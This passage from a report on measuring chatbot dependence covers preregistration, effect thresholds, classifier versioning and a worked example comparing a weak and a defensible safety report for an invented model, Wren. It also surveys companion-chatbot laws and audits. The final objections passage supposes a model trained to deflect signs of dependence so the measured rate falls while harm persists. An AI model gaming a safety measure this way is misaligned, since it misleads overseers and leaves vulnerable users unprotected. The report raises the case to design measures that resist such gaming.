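A plan has to be specific to be useful. If a company preregisters only that it will measure "emotional dependence", it has fixed one of its five choices and can still produce 36 different figures. It should publish the exact questions or rubric, the threshold, the time window, who counts as a user, the classifier version, and how it will handle missing answers. It can still change the plan for a good reason, such as a bug that deletes a week of logs, as long as it reports the change and, where possible,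 the result under the original plan.

Preregistration is also less convincing when the data already exist. Orben (2020), in *Using longitudinal data to explore young peoples social media use*, points out that researchers have to prove they have not already looked at the data. This is hard with public surveys, which is one reason she used specification curves. It is even harder for an AI company whose staff see usage figures every day. The company can avoid the problem by registering a plan for data that do not exist yet, such as next month's conversations.

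Registered Reports are a stronger safeguard. Researchers submit their plan to a journal, where reviewers examine it, and the journal can accept the study before anyone collects the data. If the researchers follow the plan, the journal publishes the results whatever they are, so null results get published too. Reviewers can also point out a bad questionnaire while there is still time to replace it. Registered Reports on AI dependence seem to be very rare, if any exist.

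The main drawback is that review can take months, and by then the company may have replaced the model. Governments may not wait for the results either. Mansfield (2025) notes that they have already based health policies on inconsistent or non-causal evidence of online harms. A company could instead reuse one plan, reviewed by outside researchers, for every release and publicly commit to publishing each result.

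Neither practice makes a bad measure valid. Even if Satchell and colleagues had preregistered every step of their friend-addiction study, a high score would not have meant that a participant was addicted to their friends.

### Deciding what size of effect matters

A large company can detect differences too small to matter, while a small study can miss serious ones. Researchers can deal with both problems by choosing in advance the smallest effect that would matter and then comparing it with the confidence interval.

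Suppose that 2% of people using the current model have problematic use, and the company decides that a rise of 0.5 percentage points with the new model would be unacceptable. If the estimated rise is 0.1 points, with a 95% interval from a fall of 0.15 to a rise of 0.35, the company can rule out an unacceptable rise. If the estimated rise is 0.35 points, with an interval from 0.10 to 0.60, the new model probably causes some harm, but the company can't yet tell whether the rise exceeds the limit. Intervals this narrow require about 24,000 people using each model. With 1,000 using each, the interval would extend about 1.2 points either side of the estimate.

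Choosing the limit is partly a moral judgment. Orben applied a common rule of thumb that people notice a change in well-being once it reaches half a standard deviation. By the median estimate from one analysis of British data, a teenager would need an extra 63 hours and 31 minutes of technology use *per day* to notice a difference. By the most negative estimate, 11 hours and 14 minutes would be enough. Orben cautions that nobody had tested the rule on these questionnaires, and that an effect too small for any one person to notice might still matter if it reaches most of the population. For a chatbot with 100 million users, a rise of half a percentage point means 500,000 more people, so a regulator might well want a stricter limit than the company.

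### Holding back data and freezing definitions

Researchers often do not know enough at the start to write a good analysis plan. They can randomly divide their data, explore one part freely, and use the other only to test what they found, as Yankouskaya and colleagues did with the LLM-D12.

A company should split chat data by user rather than by message. If one person's messages appear in both parts, a classifier may do well on the held-back part because it has learned that person's way of writing. The held-back part also works as a fresh test only once. If the company dislikes the result, changes the classifier and tries again on the same people, it is using the held-back data for exploration. Both parts also come from the same source, so a classifier that mistakes romance novels for attachment will make that mistake in each.

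A company that reports the same measure repeatedly has another problem, because it will want to improve the measure. Suppose it replaces its classifier between March and June:

| Classifier | March | June |
|---|---|---|
| Old version | 0.15% | 0.18% |
| New version | 0.08% | 0.10% |

If the company publishes the old version's figure for March and the new version's for June, signs of dependence will seem to have fallen by a third, from 0.15% to 0.10%, even though each version on its own shows a rise of at least a fifth. The company can avoid this mistake by running both versions on both months' data. OpenAI does something similar when it scores an old and a new model on the same test, although it changes the test between system cards.

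The company therefore has to keep the old classifier, its instructions and the model it runs on, even after retiring that model from its products. It also needs permission to keep a sample of old conversations so that it can run the new version on March's data. Even a frozen definition can become less accurate over time. A rubric written for typed messages may miss signs of dependence once most users switch to voice, and the figures in both columns would then be too low. Interviewing a new random sample of users every year would show whether the old definition still identifies the people it was meant to.

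## What a company could report at deployment

When a company releases a model, it will probably want to claim that the model rarely encourages dependence, that few users show signs of dependence, that the product does not increase it, and that users catch the model's errors. The table lists the minimum evidence needed for each claim and a sentence the company could defend with that evidence.

| Claim | Minimum evidence | Figures to publish | Wording the evidence allows |
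|---|---|---|---|
| The model rarely encourages dependence | Test conversations that the company has not used in training, the old and new models on the same ones, and clinicians who check the grading model | Number of scenarios, passes for each model, results that changed in each direction, clinicians' pass rates | "The new model broke our policy in x% of these difficult conversations, and the old one in y%" |
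| Few users show signs of it | A published rubric, a random sample of users, and reviewers who read both flagged and unflagged chats | Population, period, share flagged, both kinds of classifier error, corrected rate with interval | "We estimate that x% of adult users showed signs in their chats that week" |
| The product does not increase it | Random assignment, with the main outcome and the largest acceptable rise fixed in advance | Difference between groups, interval, dropout, results for vulnerable users | "A rise of more than x points over the old model is unlikely" |
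| Users catch its errors | Tasks with planted errors, which people do alone, with the old model and with the new one | Wrong answers accepted, right answers rejected, accuracy of people, of the AI and of both together | "On these tasks, people accepted x% of wrong answers" |

The wording for the third claim is narrower than the claim itself. If the comparison group keeps the old model, the trial can show only whether the new model causes more dependence than the old one. To say that the product does not increase dependence, the company needs a comparison group that doesn't use it. People in that group can't depend on the product, so researchers should ask both groups about dependence on any AI system, and about sleep, work and time with friends.

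### Before and after release

On the day it releases a model, a company can report the results of offline tests and short experiments with volunteers. It cannot yet report how many of the model's users are dependent, because hardly anyone has used it. If the company includes a rate from real users, that rate comes from an older model or a small early trial, and the company should state which.

The company can search chats for signs of dependence within weeks of deployment, but it should wait at least a month because, at first, some people will be trying the model out of curiosity and others will be upset about losing the old one. A trial that looks for failed attempts to cut down needs about three months, and a study of fading skills needs six or more.

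The company could therefore publish one part of its report on release day and the rest on dates it announces in advance. Some results will arrive after the company has replaced the model, but they are still worth publishing because they show whether the release-day tests predicted what happened to users.

### A weak report

Suppose an invented company, Halden, replaces its chatbot model Wren 4 with Wren 5 in March. In June it publishes this:

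> Wren 5 is the safest Wren yet. It passed 97% of tests for emotional reliance, up from 91%. Only 0.02% of messages show signs of dependence, and a study of 60,000 users found no significant effect on problematic use. People using Wren 5 answered 88% of questions correctly, while people working alone answered 74% correctly.

Every figure is accurate, but readers cannot tell how hard the tests were, how many people wrote the 0.02% of messages, or how large an effect the study could have missed. Halden also chose the most flattering result from each study.

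### The same results in a defensible report

Halden could have published the first part of its report in March:

> Outside clinicians wrote 600 scenarios in which a simulated user becomes increasingly reliant on the chatbot. Halden did not use them in training. Wren 5 followed Halden's published policy throughout 582 conversations (97.0%, with a 95% interval of 95.3% to 98.1%), and Wren 4 throughout 546 (91.0%). Wren 5 passed 45 scenarios that Wren 4 failed, and failed nine that Wren 4 passed. A grading model produced these scores. Clinicians who rated a random 200 of the scenarios without seeing the model's scores were stricter, passing 93% of Wren 5's conversations and 87% of Wren 4's, a gain of 6 points (0.9 to 11.1). Ordinary conversations are much easier, so these failure rates do not apply to everyday use. In a separate experiment, 900 adults answered yes-or-no questions alone, with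 Wren 4 or with Wren 5. Halden planted errors in 10% of the AI's answers. People accepted 44% of wrong answers from Wren 5 and 38% from Wren 4, a rise of 6 points (0.6 to 11.4). They rejected 8% of right answers from Wren 5 and 11% from Wren 4. They got 88% of questions right with Wren 5, 86% with Wren 4 and 74% alone, compared with 90% for the AI's answers. Halden does not yet know how Wren 5 affects its users. It will publish results from chats and a randomised trial on 15 June, and tests of unaided skill in September, whatever they show. Its registered plan sets half a percentage point as the largest acceptable rise in problematic use.

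The second part would follow in June:

> Halden took a random sample of 200,000 adults who used Wren in English or Spanish on a personal account between 1 and 7 June. Software flagged 400 of them (0.20%) for signs of emotional dependence, as defined in the published rubric. Of the 400, 240 let trained reviewers read their chats, and the reviewers confirmed signs in 132 (55%). Halden also invited 15,000 unflagged people, of whom 6,000 agreed to a review, and reviewers found signs in three. Halden estimates that 0.16% of these users showed signs that week (0.12% to 0.26%). The estimate would be 0.20% if all 160 flagged people who refused a review had signs, and 0.12% if none did. Halden cannot tell how refusals among unflagged people affect the result. The estimate leaves out people under 18, the 12% of adult users who write in other languages, and anyone whose chats do not reveal their dependence.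 The software flagged 0.32% of users aged 18 to 24 and 0.16% of older adults. In February, when users had Wren 4, the same version of the software flagged 0.19%. The rise of 0.01 points (a fall of 0.02 to a rise of 0.04) could be due to chance. Halden also randomly assigned 80,000 consenting adults to Wren 4 or Wren 5 for 12 weeks, and 30,000 in each group answered the final survey. The plan defined problematic use as a failed attempt to cut down together with trouble at work, at school or at home because of AI use, both in the past month. The rate was 2.1% with Wren 5 and 1.9% with Wren 4, a rise of 0.2 points (a fall of 0.02 to a rise of 0.42). This rules out a rise above the limit of 0.5 points among people who answered, but not a smaller one. Among the 6,000 respondents who were lonely at the start, the rate was 5.6% with Wren 5 and 4.6% with Wren 4, a rise of 1.0 point (a fall of 0.1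 to a rise of 2.1), so Halden cannot rule out an unacceptable rise in this group. A quarter of participants did not answer the survey. If their rate was 1.4 points higher with Wren 5 than with Wren 4, the estimated rise for all participants would reach the limit. No group went without AI, so the trial cannot show whether Wren itself makes people dependent.

The three people the software missed account for almost a third of the 0.16%, because each unflagged person reviewed represents about 33 people in the sample, compared with fewer than two for each flagged person reviewed. They are also the main reason the interval is so wide. Reviewing more unflagged users would give Halden a more precise estimate.

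The trial's result also looks less reassuring than "no significant effect" suggests. If five million adults use Wren, a rise of 0.2 percentage points means 10,000 more people with problematic use, and a rise of 0.42 points means 21,000.

People accepted a larger share of Wren 5's wrong answers than of Wren 4's, but they may still accept fewer wrong answers in total if Wren 5 is wrong half as often in ordinary use.

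Most readers will see only a sentence or two of a report like this, so Halden should write those sentences itself. It could write, for example, "In one week in June, about 0.16% of adult users showed signs of emotional dependence in their chats. Wren 5 may have slightly increased problematic use compared with Wren 4, and we cannot rule out a larger increase among lonely people."

### What the law asks for

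California, New York and China all regulate companion chatbots, but their laws don't require companies to publish a rate of dependence.

| Law | Status in December 2026 | Rule on time | Rule on dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 243 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Break reminder at least every three hours for users known to be minors | None |
| California's SB 1119 (Adam's Law) | Takes effect on 1 January 2027, with most duties from 1 July | Default limits for children of one hour a session and two hours a day | Reasonable measures to stop a chatbot encouraging a child to rely on it for emotional support |
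| New York's companion law | In force since 5 November 2025 | Notice at the start and at least every three hours that the user is not talking to a human | None |
| China's Interim Measures | In force since 15 July 2026 | Reminder after every two hours of continuous use | Ban on inducing emotional dependence and damaging real relationships, and a reminder for users with signs of excessive dependence |

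SB 243 requires companies to measure only suicidal thoughts. *Senate Bill No. 243* (LegiScan, 2025) requires "evidence-based methods" for this but, according to the Daily Journal, gives no guidance on which methods are suitable. From July 2027, companies must report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services. The report may contain only that number and descriptions of the company's protocols, so it cannot include the number of users. A company that made 50,000 referrals among 50 million users would look worse than one that made 5,000 among 500,000, although its rate would be a tenth as high.

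Earlier drafts of SB 243 went further, with independent audits and a ban on reward systems that encourage addictive engagement, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. The Decoder reports that legislators also dropped a requirement to track how often chatbots brought up suicide first.

Adam's Law, named after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025, brought back audits. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that OpenAI supported the law. Eichen and Leong (2026) write in *Adam's Law* that it will probably cover some general-purpose chatbots as well as companion apps. A company that lets children use its chatbot must assess the risks to them before releasing a new or substantially modified version. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), the company must cite the public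 benchmarks it consulted and describe any other tests, or explain why it used only public benchmarks. Halden could submit much of its March report as part of this assessment if it had tested conversations with children.

The law doesn't set a pass mark or define reliance. Its list of harms doesn't name dependence, although severe psychological or emotional harm could include it. The law's wording also seems to leave a gap between January 2027, when it deletes SB 243's three-hour reminder, and July, when its own time limits start.

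New York requires companies to look for suicidal thoughts and self-harm, but not for dependence (New York State Senate, *Section 1701*, 2025). Notifying users that they are not talking to a human (New York State Senate, *Section 1702*, 2025) is unlikely to help the teenagers on Reddit who grieved for characters they knew were artificial.

China's rules come closest to a duty to detect dependence. The law firm City-Yuwa's full Japanese translation, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), shows two separate duties. A company that finds signs of excessive dependence or addiction in a user must remind them, for example in a pop-up, that the content comes from an AI. It must also remind every user about the time after every two hours of continuous use. Latham & Watkins' English summary, *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), wrongly ties the two-hour reminder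 to signs of dependence.

The Measures require companies to be able to warn of excessive dependence, but they don't define dependence or specify how accurately a company must detect it. A company with a poor detector will find fewer cases and send fewer reminders. Dong and Wang (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, a Chinese law article, argue that the Measures need clearer definitions and that regulators should consider users' mental condition when deciding who is vulnerable. Companies must submit a safety assessment to the provincial authorities when they launch a service or reach 100,000 monthly users. The assessment covers how long people use the service, but the Measures don't list a rate of dependence among its contents.

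Time spent with a chatbot is a poor measure of dependence. Someone who talks to a companion for 100 minutes four times a day might never reach China's two-hour threshold. Adam's Law avoids this problem with a daily limit, but the limit applies to each company's chatbots separately, so a child could spend two hours on each of three services. A time limit can still be a sensible precaution, for example to protect children's sleep. But a company should not report the number of users who reach a limit as the number who are dependent.

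The EU doesn't yet seem to specifically require companies to measure or report dependence on chatbots. The law firm Goodwin (2025) described the EU AI Act's obligations for chatbots as generally minimal. On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) write in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* that it would regulate addictive design. The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams* (2026) gives the example of letting users turn off endless scrolling, and its list of the services covered does not mention chatbots. The European Parliament and the Council have not yet taken positions on the proposal (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, *The Digital Fairness Act*, 2026).

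### How outsiders could check the report

Under Adam's Law, large companies that let children use their chatbots must commission an audit by 2029 and then every two years. The auditor reports whether the company has suitable policies and follows them, and describes how the company tested its safeguards. A company could pass this audit without knowing how many children depend on its chatbot.

A more useful audit would test the classifier. The auditor would draw a new random sample of users, ask for their permission, and have reviewers label their chats before seeing the classifier's labels. The auditor could also open ordinary accounts and hold scripted conversations that contain clear signs of dependence. If the classifier flagged 80% of these conversations in a demonstration but only 20% in live use, the company would be running a different system from the one it had described.

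Outside researchers also need data to study questions the company has not asked. They could send their analysis code to a secure system that holds the chats, and receive only the results. Company staff could remove identifying details, but could not block a finding because it was embarrassing. *SB 1119 (Padilla)*, the California Legislature's analysis of an earlier draft of the law, describes a process that would have given qualified researchers anonymised and aggregated audit data. The final law omits this process and makes audit reports sent to the Attorney General confidential. The public gets only a high-level summary on the company's website.

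Independent trials would be harder to arrange, because only the company can keep an old model running and decide who gets which version. The company could give researchers access codes for both versions and let them recruit participants, assign the codes at random and run the surveys. Before the trial starts, it could also pay the full cost into a fund managed by someone else, to protect the researchers' independence.

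The researchers' contract should also guarantee publication. Suppose a model does harm, and a company commissions four independent studies that each have an 80% chance of detecting it. The chance that at least one study misses the harm is 1 − 0.8⁴, or about 59%, and a company that could choose what to publish could release only that one. If the company has to list every study in a public register before the study starts, outsiders can ask what happened to the unpublished ones.

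### Objections

Reading people's chats is a serious intrusion, even for a good purpose. Halden's reviewers read the chats of 6,240 people, all of whom had agreed, while software processed the rest. Asking for permission made the estimate less certain because so many people refused, but companies should accept a wider interval rather than read chats without permission. China's Measures also bar companies from giving users' chats to third parties without clear consent, unless another law allows it. Some users may still write less openly once they know that software is looking for signs of dependence, so companies should not keep flags on named accounts for longer than the study requires.

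Competitors could learn very little about how to build a model from a rubric and a table of error rates, so the risk of helping them is a weak reason for companies to withhold these details. Anthropic's researchers have already published their full rubrics. Test conversations need to stay out of training, so an outside auditor could keep the current set secret and publish each set after retiring it.

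Cost is a stronger objection for small companies than for large ones. If each of Halden's 6,240 reviews took half an hour and reviewers earned $60 an hour, the reviews would cost about $187,000. Paying 60,000 survey respondents $5 each would add $300,000. A company with billions in revenue can afford this, but a start-up may not be able to. Adam's Law exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million from audits until 2032. A start-up can also make fewer claims. If it has run only an offline test, it can report the result and say that it does not know how many of its users are dependent.

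Even a detailed report may be biased if the company writes the policy, chooses the threshold and grades the results. Audits reduce this problem, but an auditor who wants the company to hire them again has a reason to be lenient. A regulator or an industry fund could choose the auditor instead, and the company could let outsiders set the largest acceptable rise in problematic use.

The hardest problem is that a company's figures can improve even when its users are no better off. Suppose Halden trains Wren 6 to change the subject whenever someone says they can't cope without it. The share of users whose chats show signs of dependence might fall from 0.16% to 0.08%, even if just as many people were losing sleep or missing work. To detect this, Halden needs a measure that its training teams do not try to improve. For example, outside clinicians could interview a new random sample of users about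 their lives each year. Halden could commit in advance to stop citing the test score and the chat figure as evidence of progress if both improve over three releases while the interviews show no change.
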